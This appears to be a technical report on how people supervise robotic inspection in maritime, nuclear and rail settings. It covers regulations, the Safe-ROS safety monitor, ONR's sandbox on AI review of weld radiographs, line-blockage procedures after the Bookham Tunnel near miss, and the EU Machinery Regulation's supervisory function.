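### Maritime rules for remote operators

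The main maritime rules on remote operation apply to surface vessels. They matter to underwater inspection because an uncrewed boat may carry the robot, relay its messages or collect it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers submerged vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | No, it covers surface cargo ships |
| UK Workboat Code Edition 3 | In force since 13 December 2023 | No, its regulations exclude them |
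| UK exemption for remotely operated vessels of 2.5 to under 4.5 metres | Valid until 31 December 2027 | Written for surface vessels, but allows towed underwater survey equipment |
| UK exemption for autonomous vessels under 2.5 metres | In effect since 5 August 2024 | Written for surface vessels |

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of its code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The present code requires every ship to have a human master, either on board or at a remote operations centre. Remote operators must have enough time and information to take control, and should always be able and prepared to do so. The code sets no standard number of ships per operator. Each ship has its own staffing document, and a centre that operates several ships also needs an approved plan for sharing the work. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, that approval may need to be reviewed.

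In Britain, *The Workboat Code Edition 3* (2023) applies to new workboats. Existing certified boats generally have until their next renewal examination or 13 December 2026, whichever is later, to comply. The underlying regulations, *The Merchant Shipping (Small Workboats and Pilot Boats) Regulations 2023* (2023), cover remotely operated unmanned vessels but exclude "submersible vessels".

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024) provides guidance for operators of uncrewed workboats. Only one person may be master of a vessel at a time, and that person must be physically present at a remote operations centre. Watches should overlap so that the outgoing operator can brief the next one, and breaks should include fresh air and natural light. Training covers the effects of signal delay and how screens can distort an operator's judgement of distance. If too few qualified people are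 available, the vessel should enter a safe state.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026) allows remotely operated vessels of 2.5 to under 4.5 metres to operate without a certificate if they meet certain conditions. A human must supervise the vessel constantly and have the means to take control at any time. The vessel must not be capable of more than 6 knots, and its speed must allow for delays in detecting a collision hazard. The owner must also have a plan for recovering it after a sustained loss of contact. The vessel may tow survey equipment under water if the remote centre can launch, recover and monitor that equipment.

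An inspection robot without a cable could not meet these conditions during a dive. If regulators applied the same definition of "constant supervision" to submerged vehicles, they would in effect require a cable or a very short range. A more practical rule might require only an approved plan and tested abort rules while the robot is submerged, and closer supervision once it surfaces and has a radio link. The case for closer supervision is strongest at the surface, where the robot is among boats whose crews may not expect it.

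The regulatory position of a small robot that travels along the surface before or after a dive is less clear. *MGN 702 (M) Amendment 2 Maritime autonomous surface ships* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2026) concerns craft under 2.5 metres and defines them broadly, as every kind of vessel or craft "used in navigation" that can operate autonomously or remotely for any part of its voyage. The owner of a pier robot should ask the agency whether this includes the trip to the pick-up area. Either way, two of the notice's provisions would be useful on the robot: an identification mark in a contrasting colour above the waterline, and a way to make the robot more visible to other boats.

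## Nuclear inspection, with independent safety monitors and human review of images

Unlike a submersible, a robot on a nuclear site can usually send live video to its operator. So far, operators have usually needed that video to drive the robot. KHG, Germany's emergency service for nuclear accidents, teleoperates its entire fleet of ground robots and drones. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise with KHG's robots and concludes that demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of poor performance.

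### The KHG exercise

When KHG sends robots to an accident, it also sends a truck containing a control room, which it parks at a safe distance and supplies with filtered air. In the exercise, robotics researchers trained as operators. They mainly used a robot with wheels, climbing flippers, four cameras and an arm. A smaller robot followed with another camera so that the trainee could see the main robot from outside, as KHG does on every remote mission. Each robot had its own operator, so the main robot's work required two people.

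The hardest mission simulated an accident in a contaminated room. The trainee had to:

1. drive to the room, hook the door handle with a wire loop, and reverse while pulling the door open
2. climb a steep ramp in the doorway
3. find a "radioactive" object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container
4. close the container, drive out and shut the door.

Three trainees each did this once, taking about 65 minutes on average. Two needed a team member standing near the robot to guide them as they brought it out. In a real accident nobody could stand there, so in those two runs the robot might have been stuck inside.

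The cameras had narrow views, the light was sometimes poor and the pictures arrived late. The arm was also hard to control, and trainees had to work out what was happening while moving it. As they tired, they made many unnecessary movements.

This evidence comes from the researchers' experience, notes and informal conversations with KHG staff. They did not measure workload or compare the robot with a more automated one, and KHG's regular operators might have coped better. Still, if an hour of driving exhausts a trainee, automating some of the driving should help. Chiou and colleagues recommend variable autonomy as a way to introduce autonomous functions gradually. They also found emergency services cautious about new technology that nobody has evaluated systematically.

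### Who controls the robots now

Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, first tried a Spot robot in 2021. By 2023/24, a customised Spot was completing inspection routes in a highly radioactive area, according to Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* In March 2025, Sellafield Ltd reported that operators in nearby Whitehaven had controlled a Spot on the site over a secure network, using live video. The company plans to make the robots part of routine work and to expand remote operation.

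In the Whitehaven trial, the operators moved off the site but still drove the robot. The operator was even more closely involved in a swabbing trial in early 2026. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes software that turned the operator's hand movements into commands for Spot's arm in real time, so that the arm could wipe a surface that had mock contamination on it.

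At Dounreay in Scotland, an old electrical switch had become too dangerous for people to operate. The UK Atomic Energy Authority describes how an operator in another room used the robot Spot to work the switch with a pole. In an earlier job there, Spot mapped a four-storey cell that had been closed for 25 years. A team of 12 supported those trials, according to *Robot proves itself in Dounreay radioactive area*, so using a robot to keep people out of a cell may not reduce the number of people the job needs.

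In March 2026, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began flying tiny drones inside the containment vessel of Unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi. They had to fit through the only available opening, which was about 14 cm across, according to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026). Each weighed 95 grams, and the first two flew for about eight minutes each, according to World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor*. Operators controlled the drones remotely and flew them one at a time around the debris, as San Mateo Daily Journal's *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* reports. An eight-minute flight requires a lot of concentration but is too short for the decline in attention that psychologists find in long watches.

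Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has built tiny robots to inspect waste pipes at the Hanford nuclear site from the inside, according to Offshore Engineer's *Crawling to the Rescue* (2026). A robot that breaks down in such a narrow space can be a problem even if it hits nothing. Chiou and colleagues note that high radiation tends to disable robots, and that a disabled robot may block the way for later ones.

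A Spot robot at JET, a former fusion experiment in England, has done more of its own driving. Software called AutoInspect controlled the robot as it mapped the building and took sensor readings. It had to avoid obstacles and the staff decommissioning the site, according to UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*. When software steers a robot near people, the dutyholder needs evidence that something will stop the robot if the software makes a mistake.

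### How Safe-ROS stops a robot

An independent safety monitor is a separate system that checks a robot against safety rules and can stop or correct it. The whiskers that cut power to Anderson and Dennis's pond robot are a very simple example. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a software monitor for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store. Safe-ROS is named after the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many robots use to pass messages between programs.

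The ordinary control software uses a laser scanner to locate the robot on a map, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels. These methods usually work, but a noisy sensor or a wrong position can send the robot too close to a wall. The monitor works like this:

1. A separate program, the safety agent, reads the scanner's distances.
2. If the shortest distance is under 5 cm, the agent records the belief that the robot is too close.
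3. The agent has only one plan, which is to send a stop signal when it holds that belief.
4. A small program between the control software and the wheels normally passes on every speed command. After a stop signal, it replaces them all with a speed of zero.

The control software can keep sending movement commands, but they no longer reach the wheels. The agent does not have to determine why the robot came too close, so it is simple enough for engineers to check its decisions mathematically, which they could not do for the whole navigation system.

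Benjumea and colleagues used three kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped | A tool explored every possible run of the agent's program | How soon the robot stops, and whether the wheels have really stopped |
| After a stop signal, only zero-speed commands go out | A computer-checked proof about a model of the small program | Whether the program on the robot matches the model |
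| The robot stops near obstacles | Simulation, and a laboratory with cones and barrels | How often it would fail |

The requirement was for the robot to stop immediately, but the tool could not handle deadlines, so the proof uses "eventually" instead. An agent that took a minute to respond would still pass. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" itself, just after sending the signal, so the proof would hold even if the brakes had failed. A safety case would need separate evidence from the wheels that the robot had stopped.

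In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. They do not give the number of trials, so the result does not establish a failure rate.

Five centimetres leaves a robot very little room to stop. A robot that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 17.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, and to stop within 5 cm it could travel no faster than about 0.23 m/s. A developer would have to set the distance for the actual robot and measure it from the robot's edge rather than from the scanner.

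The monitor was also less independent than intended because it shared the scanner and the computer with the control software, the same weakness as the shared camera on the lineside robot. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say a final version should ideally have separate processors and sensors.

### What the monitor leaves to the operator

A monitor like this relieves the operator of having to notice a sudden hazard after a long quiet period and react within a second or two, which people do badly. But on a real site, the operator would have to decide after each stop whether the way was clear. In simulation, the monitor stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software, and the monitor still triggered several times afterwards.

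Stopping may also leave the robot somewhere harmful, such as beside a strong radiation source that gradually damages its electronics. Benjumea and colleagues therefore call for a fuller safety argument that defines safe states and recovery procedures.

It is also unclear whether the robot restarts by itself. In the paper's description, it moves again once the stop signals cease, but in the mathematical model a stop lasts until another message cancels it. A robot that resumes by itself could surprise a worker who has stepped in front of it and then stepped back. Keeping the robot stopped until it receives such a message would make it easier to require the operator's approval.

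The agent checks only one rule. It would not keep the robot out of a radiation hot spot or detect a faulty radiation sensor, and each additional rule needs its own measurement and checks. Some rules also conflict with the task. A 5 cm limit would have stopped KHG's robot before it could hook the door handle, so a robot that has to touch objects might need a limit on force instead.

Researchers at York have worked on the assurance of a robotic arm for nuclear decommissioning and demonstrated this work to regulators and industry (University of York, *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning*, 2025). RAICo, the robotics collaboration that also adapted Spot for Dounreay, funded the work.

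### The RAIN principles

The idea of putting a simple checker over complicated software was already in a 2021 white paper from RAIN, a British research hub for nuclear robotics. Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, call the checker a "governor" and recommend it for software that is hard to analyse, such as machine learning. The governor should be simpler than whatever it checks, and may need its own hardware. Their seven main recommendations are, in paraphrase:

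1. Assure the hardware as well as the software, including whether its materials can withstand radiation.
2. Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment.
3. Combine mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, and use the strongest methods on the parts that matter most for safety.
4. Make the autonomous parts as transparent and easy to check as possible.
5. Define each task and mission clearly.
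6. Continue checking the robot while it runs.
7. Trace every requirement through the design to the finished robot.

Safe-ROS follows several of these closely, including the combination of methods. Even a crude simulation can be valuable. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test.

The white paper also recommends starting with a remote-controlled robot and handing tasks to software in stages. Even after that, the operator should keep remote control as a backup. The developer would therefore have to show that the control link is safe too, and the operator would need enough practice to drive a robot that usually drives itself. Given the KHG exercise, it would be unwise to assume that someone can learn this during an emergency.

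The developer should be able to show that people can reach the robot safely or remove it, even if the whole system fails. A software barrier can make such recoveries rarer by stopping the robot in a buffer zone before it gets stuck against a physical barrier. The zone has to be wide enough for the robot to react and stop from its highest speed.

One principle seems too strict because it allows operators near a robot only after someone has demonstrated that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". A heavy robot that walks on stairs would probably never meet this standard, because it could fall on someone. ALARP is less strict, since it allows some risk to remain. In practice, a site might keep people off the stairs while the robot is using them.

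Ethical risks include monitoring workers. A log of the operator's commands could help a team plan breaks by showing slow reactions late in a shift. Luckcuck and colleagues want people to know about such records and consent to them, and do not want the records used for surveillance.

### Two uses of AI to judge images

A safety monitor that stops a robot from hitting a pipe cannot tell whether the pipe is cracked. Between September 2025 and March 2026, British regulators and nuclear companies used a regulatory sandbox to examine how AI might make such judgements. In a sandbox, both sides work through a proposal before anyone applies to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises the results, but it is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

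The first proposal, from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station, concerned radiographs, X-ray-like images that can reveal pores and cracks in welds. A person currently examines them. In the proposal, one AI component would separate images without defects from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would examine every image with an actionable defect but only occasionally check the cleared ones. Elsewhere, the report describes the radiographer as checking only a sample of the AI's decisions, a much lighter form of review. A developer would need to settle which form of review applies before claiming any benefit from the radiographer.

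The target is the current industry standard of detecting at least 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. Software could show that it meets this standard by finding 29 out of 29 representative defects, or 45 out of 46. However, the developers trained and tested the software only on images with defects, so the test gives little evidence of how often the software would raise a false alarm about a sound weld.

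The other proposal, from Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, concerned radioactive waste and had two applications:

- **Sludge.** Software watches video of falling drops of sludge, estimates how runny it is, and advises how full to make a storage container. A qualified person decides. The preliminary target is to judge at least two drops correctly in every set of three.
- **Sorting.** Software picks out particular items from mixed waste, a job that people do now. A gamma detector, which does not use AI, then checks whether the items it picked out are radioactive.

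The manual sorting process has put no items in the wrong waste category, and the companies want to match that record while working faster. The software's detection performance is about 80%. If this means it finds 80 out of every 100 items it is looking for, it misses 20. The gamma detector, as described, checks only the items the software has found, so it could correct a false alarm but not a missed item. A detector that also scanned the remaining waste would provide much better protection.

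ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but their safety will depend on the detailed design.

### Missed defects and false alarms

Developers can usually make detection software more sensitive, so that it misses fewer defects but flags more sound welds. ONR treats this as a choice for the system's requirements, because false alarms cost extra work and missed defects create a safety risk. Here is an invented example with 10,000 radiographs, of which 100 show actionable defects:

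| | More sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable defects flagged | 98 | 90 |
| Other images flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Flagged images for the radiographer to examine | 1,088 | 189 |
| Actionable defects among the cleared images | 2 | 10 |

The less sensitive setting meets the 90% target, but it passes ten bad welds as sound. If the radiographer checked a random 5% of the cleared images, or about 490, there would be a 60% chance that the sample would include none of the ten. Such checks can detect a general decline in the software's performance, but they are a poor way to catch individual defects.

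The more sensitive setting leaves only two defects among the cleared images, but nine out of ten flagged images are false alarms. If alarm fatigue led the radiographer to dismiss one real defect in ten, about 12 defects would pass in total, more than with the less sensitive setting and a careful radiographer.

A company could instead have both the radiographer and the software examine every image. Each could catch defects the other missed, although a faint defect is hard for both to detect. The radiographer should record a judgement before seeing the software's result; otherwise the two judgements are not independent. But this arrangement saves no labour, and much of the commercial appeal comes from having people examine fewer images. ONR reports an estimated benefit of around £20 million for a typical new power station.

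The consequences of a missed defect also depend on whether later checks catch it. A later pressure test might reveal a leaking weld, but the 2026 route map ranks a defect that nobody can detect until it fails among the most serious failures. ONR also expects developers to consider the whole workflow, including any later protection.

### Clear roles, fatigue and loss of skill

The sandbox participants discussed both the AI's accuracy and the people who work with it. ONR wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and limits on what each may decide. For the welds, this might mean software can clear an image but only a radiographer can accept a defect. It should also be clear who may overrule the software and whether the radiographer needs to give a reason.

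ONR lists attention, fatigue and urgent handovers as difficulties for human oversight. Urgent handovers are less likely with radiographs than with a moving robot, because radiographs can wait until morning, but one could still occur if the software failed while a production line was waiting for results. The company would have to choose between delaying the line and asking a radiographer to examine hundreds of images in a hurry. A limit on images per shift, agreed in advance, would make that decision easier.

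Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In the invented example with the less sensitive setting, the radiographer sees about 680 images instead of 10,000, including fewer ordinary welds. After several years, they may find it harder to recognise a subtle defect or to do all the work when the software is unavailable. ONR considers this loss of skill especially important where people make the final decision, or where losing the AI could affect safety. A company could have radiographers regularly examine complete batches without the software. It could also add old images with known defects to the cleared pile to test both the software and the person checking it.

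Companies can start with stricter checks and relax them as evidence accumulates. ONR recommends planning for this from the beginning, because a sorting plant with no room for a manual station cannot easily add one later. Companies also need to reassess the system when its task changes, because software that works on new submarine welds may do badly on an inspection robot's photographs of old concrete.

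In September 2026 the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) published a report on what regulators, insurers and lawyers need before they will accept automated decisions about inspection data. The report came from a workshop in May 2025 and aims to define what success would look like (BINDT, 2026). Speakers at the workshop included Rolls-Royce, which also took part in ONR's sandbox, and a Swedish company, which discussed how to qualify an inspection procedure that uses AI to help with detection (BINDT, *Workshop on requirements for regulatory, insurance and legal acceptance of automated decision-making*).

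An earlier BINDT workshop, in 2022, asked for action on "regulatory distortions" that arise because the law treats human and machine decisions differently. This could lead a company to keep a radiographer's signature on every weld for legal reasons, even if the radiographer only glanced at the software's answer. The images with known defects would help here too, by showing how many bad welds the radiographer catches.

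## Rail inspection, among trains and track workers

Trains cannot steer around an obstacle, and a fast one may need several hundred metres to stop. Anyone working near the track relies on the signaller to keep trains away. A robot's operator can stop the robot but has to call the signaller to stop a train. How closely the operator must supervise the robot depends largely on whether the signaller has closed the line.

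### Closed lines, open lines and depots

The rail group at the Manchester workshop had three kinds of robot to consider, according to *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*. One runs on the rails and measures their wear, one patrols the ground beside the line for landslips, and one is a robot dog that looks for cracks in wagon axles. Joly (2024), in *Common Framework Orientations*, proposes a scale for the movement of railway maintenance robots, from remote control to unattended travel. Applied to the three robots, it gives roughly this:

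| Where the robot works | What keeps it apart from trains | Supervision of its movement | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the rails of a closed line | The signaller keeps trains out | Possibly none while it works, but a person arranges the closure and ends it | The robot detects people, vehicles and obstacles in its way |
| On the ground beside an open line | Distance, a barrier or an automatic stop | Constant, unless the robot's own protection is very good | Someone can always intervene, and the robot always obeys |
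| Around wagons in a depot | Site rules and control of the area | Little or none | The robot never leaves the area |

The middle row is the least certain because the scale has no level specifically for a robot beside an open line. An unsupervised robot there would probably fall under "free and unattended movement", for which Joly expects a safety proof comparable to that for a driverless freight train.

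In a depot, supervisors can spend most of their effort checking the robot's findings. Joly gives the example of a robot that inspects brakes from below. If the software finds the brakes and verifies that they are in good condition, they pass. Otherwise, a person inspects them. The developer has to prove that the threshold for passing brakes without a person is safe. Someone also has to make sure that nobody moves the train while the robot is underneath.

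### How a signaller closes a line

Network Rail treats work within 3 metres of a line as "on or near the line" if there is no permanent fence or structure in between, according to RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Bookham Tunnel, Surrey* (2026). The hypothetical lineside robot, which stays 3 metres from the nearest rail, would be just outside this zone until it used a track crossing.

Work inside the zone needs a formal plan for keeping people and trains apart. The safest plans usually involve closing the line. In a line blockage, the signaller keeps trains out of a stretch between two defined points, such as signals. A possession is a more extensive closure in which engineers control the track. The person in charge on site often also acts as controller of site safety, briefing the group and supervising its safety.

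The person in charge and the signaller agree a line blockage by telephone, so the railway has rules for spoken communication. *Making that call*, from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), asks staff to be accurate, brief, clear and professional, and to use the phonetic alphabet and the 24-hour clock. One person should lead the call, but Network Rail's *Safety hour discussion pack* warns that staff often misunderstand what leading a call means.

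The listener then repeats the message back. In Sydney, speakers use the standard phrase "read back" to ask for the message exactly as the listener received it, according to RailSafe's *Spoken and written communication*. Even a small omission can make a message ambiguous. RailSafe's *Comms Sense* (2026) describes a driver who identified a signal as "3.22" instead of "SEIRA 3.22", which the signaller could have confused with similarly numbered signals nearby. But RSSB's *Clear and concise comms* also advises against monotonous and unnecessary repetition.

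### The calls at Bookham Tunnel

The near miss at Bookham Tunnel began with a planner who misread a spreadsheet. Two faulty telephones were at Bookham, but the planner booked a blockage for Mickleham Tunnel, on another line nearby. RAIB reconstructed the calls that followed:

| Time | What happened | The clue that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The person in charge said they were "at Bookham" and asked for the Down Portsmouth line | That line runs through Mickleham Tunnel |
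| 11:12 | The signaller granted the blockage and read out its limits | The person in charge did not repeat them, and neither mentioned the group's location |
| 11:15 | The group had walked through the tunnel and gave up the blockage | No train had been due, so nothing seemed wrong |
| 11:23 | The person in charge tested a telephone at Bookham Tunnel | The signaller's panel labels that telephone by location |
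| 11:39 | The signaller granted the same blockage for the walk back | Again, neither checked the group's location |
| About 11:41 | A train passed the group in the tunnel | |
| 11:46 | The person in charge gave up the blockage and mentioned the train | The signaller now recognised the limits as Mickleham's |

Repeating the limits back would probably not have prevented this. That catches misheard messages, but here both people had matching paperwork for the wrong tunnel. They needed to compare the blockage with the group's actual position. The Rule Book requires the caller to give the location of the work but does not specify how. It also does not require the signaller to work out where the caller is in relation to the blockage. Signallers tend to identify places by signal numbers, while track staff know them as tunnels and bridges.

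Three mandatory checks of the paperwork had also missed the error. The person in charge forwarded a second, 39-page plan four minutes after the first, which left about six seconds to read each page. In one year, Network Rail counted 17 serious irregularities in which staff were in the wrong place or working on an open line.

Similar incidents have had other causes. Near Dundee in 2018, planners blocked the line about 2 miles east of the station when the work was 2 miles west. The mileage looked right because it increases from zero in both directions. At Fishguard in 2024, the person in charge strayed outside the safe area and got clear of a train with two seconds to spare, according to RSSB's *Track worker near miss at Fishguard*. In New Zealand in April 2025, two workers drove along a line they believed was protected, but train control did not know they were there. One jumped clear before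 a freight train hit his vehicle, according to TAIC, the country's transport accident investigator.

A robot could prevent some of these errors by reporting its position independently of the paperwork. But if planners load its route from the same incorrect spreadsheet, the robot may also go to the wrong tunnel.

### Who speaks for the robot

Suppose a robot is to inspect 2 km of rail during a line blockage, with its operator in an office. British rules do not yet appear to specify who should speak for it. Sydney's rules for one type of blockage require a nominated Protection Officer at all times, who receives the protection number from the signaller, according to RailSafe. A similar rule would suit robots, because the signaller would have one person to call. The request might then go as follows:

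1. **Plan.** The person in charge checks that the robot's route lies inside the limits of the blockage.
2. **Request.** The person in charge calls the signaller, states that the blockage is for one robot, and gives both the limits and the robot's measured position. The signaller checks that they match.
3. **Grant.** The signaller keeps trains out, then gives an authority number and a time to call back. The person in charge repeats all of it.
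4. **Release.** The person in charge passes the limits to the operator, who repeats them and lets the robot onto the track.
5. **Work.** If anyone's shift ends, the replacement takes over the blockage formally. TfL's *CR3180 Line Blockage Form* (2022) has spaces for a new signaller and a new controller of site safety. A robot's form would also need one for a new operator.
6. **Leave.** The operator brings the robot off the track, and somebody confirms that it is clear.
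7. **Hand back.** The person in charge gives up the blockage, and the signaller records the time and lets trains run again.

If the operator is also the person in charge, nobody has to pass on the limits in step 4, which removes one chance of a mistake. But that person may have to take a call from the signaller while steering the robot, so two people seem better for a robot that needs frequent help.

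Software might eventually replace the telephone. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, has studied autonomous trains running on an industrial site under a permit that is fixed, changing, or set by the yard's traffic control. A digital permit would prevent misheard numbers, but it would not have prevented the Bookham error, which was in the data before anyone made a call.

The signaller may also want protection in addition to the blockage. One common device has to be put on the track by hand, which did not suit the group at Bookham because they were moving between two sites. RSSB's *IWA, COSS or PC blocking a line* now includes remote disconnection of signalling equipment. Remote disconnection would be useful for a robot because nobody would have to walk out to protect it.

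### Confirming that the track is clear

The robot's message that it has left the track is weak evidence, because a position error of a few metres may make it report that it is beside the fence while it is still on the rails. In *Towards Data-Driven Railway Maintenance Supported by Autonomous Inspection Robots*, Lacorre tested a prototype on real track and found reliable positioning critical for practical use. The signaller's display may not show the robot either, because equipment designed to detect trains may not detect a light robot.

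It would be safer to require two confirmations that do not share a sensor, such as the robot's position and a fixed camera's view of it at the access gate. A person at the gate could do the same job as the camera and also check that no wheel or cover is missing. If two robots went out, the person in charge should account for both before calling the signaller.

If the operator loses contact with the robot, the line has to stay closed until someone finds the robot. The operator may be under pressure to reopen the line for a waiting train, so the plan should state who will search and how long the search is likely to take. Keeping the line closed also protects the searchers from trains.

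### Straying, trespassers and theft

The workshop's rail group was particularly concerned about robots straying into areas where trains run. According to RAIB, the Rule Book requires track workers to be in a safe place at least 10 seconds before each train arrives. If a railway applied this rule to a robot that takes 12 seconds to cross the track, the robot would need 22 seconds' warning. A train at 70 mph covers about 690 metres in that time. The driver approaching Bookham Tunnel could see only 150 to 200 metres ahead, so a robot there could not rely on detecting the train, or on the driver spotting it, in time. It should cross only with the signaller's permission.

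When the robot meets a trespasser, stopping protects the person from the robot but not from trains, so the operator should tell the signaller at once, even if the robot is in no danger. The robot should not follow or crowd the person, who might back away onto the track.

**Theft.** A thief can carry a small robot past any software boundary and drop it on the rails. If the robot detects that someone has lifted it, or disappears without explanation, the operator should call the police and also report a possible obstruction to the signaller. A tracker with its own battery would help staff find a robot that the thief had switched off.

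### Workers near the robot

Workers on a line closed to trains are still at risk from other machines. RAIB's *Two track workers struck by a wagon* (2026) reports that in March 2025, inside a possession at Port Glasgow, a crane pushed a wagon into two track workers and seriously injured one of them. RAIB recommended that Network Rail review its standards for the radio communications that control such movements. *Investigators Cite Radio Failure, Missing Lights in Port Glasgow Track Worker Strike* reports that RAIB also reminded workers to start only after a safety briefing and drew attention to the rules on lighting wagons.

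A track robot is much lighter than a wagon, but workers need similar information about it. Published tests of how a robot should signal to track workers are hard to find, so these suggestions are based on the accidents and on the robot's likely behaviour. The safety briefing could cover:

- where the robot will go and how fast
- what it does if someone steps in front of it, and whether it restarts by itself
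- where its stop button is and whom to call after pressing it
- that a robot on the rails does not mean the line is closed to trains

The last point may be the most important, because a worker who sees a robot on the rails might reasonably assume that a signaller has blocked that line. The robot may have strayed there, or the closed line may be a different one.

The robot could show one light pattern when it is moving and another when it is about to move. Train drivers must not be able to mistake these lights for railway signals. Because workers may be facing away, the robot could sound a short tone, unlike a train horn, before it restarts. It should otherwise be quiet, since its noise could keep workers from hearing a train. A team could test the lights and tone at night by asking workers wearing ear protection what the robot is about to do.

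### Trials and services in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented robot in British service is FELIX, a battery-powered trolley that Network Rail operates by remote control to measure switches and crossings, where tracks join or cross. The trade magazine RAIL (2024) reports that FELIX completes seven inspections in 15 minutes, while a single manual inspection takes 37 minutes. The comparison may leave out the time needed to close the line. A repair team goes with FELIX to fix defects as it finds them, so people are still on the track.

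Most of the other public evidence comes from demonstrations:

| Robot | Place | Was the line open? | Who supervised? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDAR, on rails | Swedish test centre, 2025 | No, test site | Not reported | Found and recorded simulated defects, then returned to base |
| Railchap, on rails | Norway, shown in Oslo in February 2025 | Not reported | Remote operator | Awaiting approval when reported |
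| Eric, a robot dog | Drainage culvert under a line in Essex, February 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Completed its first culvert inspection |

Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, says that VIDAR used precise satellite positioning and a virtual boundary, and that the tests were repeatable. The tests are good evidence that the robot can perform a planned inspection, but weaker evidence that it would find real defects in bad weather. Railchap's developers expect track maintenance to take a sixth of the time, according to Rollingstock World's *Rail inspection robot for Norway developed together with Siemens*, but this is a supplier's estimate. The Chinese company Unitree designed Eric, and Travel Tomorrow says it can enter culverts 40 to 120 cm wide, where people have difficulty working.

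Trials of remotely controlled trains offer some guidance on supervision. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (2026) reports that the delay over public mobile networks averaged about 500 milliseconds and reached about 750. Operators could shunt at up to 30 km/h, a speed at which a train travels about 6 metres during the longest delay. They needed to know the vehicle's exact position and which way they were looking. Railchap's top reported speed is lower, at 20 km/h, but the mobile signal on a remote line may be much worse than at the trial site.

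Evidence from depots is thin. Rail Forum's *Railway 200 Case Study* (2025) describes robot dogs that inspect trains and track, but it is a supplier's account. In Britain, Network Rail's *Drone trials at Romford to improve incident response across Anglia* (2026) announced flights from late summer 2026 to respond to trespassers and spot faults. Results are still hard to find.

There is even less public evidence outside Europe. The South Korean operator Korail has introduced a track inspection robot, according to Rollingstock World, but details of its supervision are scarce. In the United States, AASHTO Journal's *Volpe Center* reports a study of how people work with automated systems that measure track geometry, which are a different technology from a robot that moves by itself. It is also hard to find public figures on how often any of these robots strayed, stopped needlessly or needed rescue.

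### FELIX and the Rule Book

FELIX's main difficulty in Britain has been its classification. The Rule Book defines a trolley as hand-propelled, so FELIX counts as on-track plant, like much heavier machines. In *Updating our rules to make the most of new technology*, Carmichael writes that FELIX therefore needs a possession instead of a line blockage, and that Network Rail uses it less than it could. Carmichael, who works for RSSB, an industry-owned standards body and not a regulator, argues that the definitions have not kept up with the technology.

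In August 2025, RSSB's *Rules and standards to enable autonomous movement of inspection technologies* (2025) advertised a £100,000 research contract to identify the rules that hold back ground-based inspection robots. RSSB lists the project as under way and estimates that it will end in 2026. The Office of Rail and Road, a separate body, regulates railway safety in Britain, and its position on inspection robots is harder to find.

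European railways are working on a shared list of hazards. *Safety in the use of mobile robotics in the track area* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes just over 100 risks in four groups: the machine itself, its movement, its inspections and its repairs. The inspection risks include inaccurate information that leads maintenance staff to make unsafe decisions. The list is a useful starting point for a hazard analysis, but it comes from a research project and does not authorise a robot to use the track.

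RSSB has a good case for reconsidering FELIX's classification. A possession brings more controls, but the Port Glasgow accident happened inside one, and if the rules discourage use of the robot, more people may have to go out with gauges. However, Bookham shows how easily a line blockage can protect the wrong place. It seems reasonable to allow small, slow robots to work under a line blockage if the signaller receives independent evidence of where they are and when they have left. The repair team that walks behind FELIX would still need its own safety arrangements, because a rule written for a trolley may not protect them adequately.

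## What the law requires and what evidence regulators expect

Railway, maritime and nuclear rules mainly govern where and how a robot works, while product law governs how its manufacturer builds it. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive and set rules on how people supervise mobile robots. A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Robots that went on the market under the old directive before the new rules start can stay on sale. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and a Northern Ireland Assembly note on a recent amendment gives the same start date.

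### The supervisory function

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a device through which a person can watch it remotely and send it a few orders. The function has to meet these conditions:

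1. It gives the operator a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position.
2. It alerts the operator to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention.
3. It lets the operator only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
4. It permits those orders only when the operator can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
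5. If the function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

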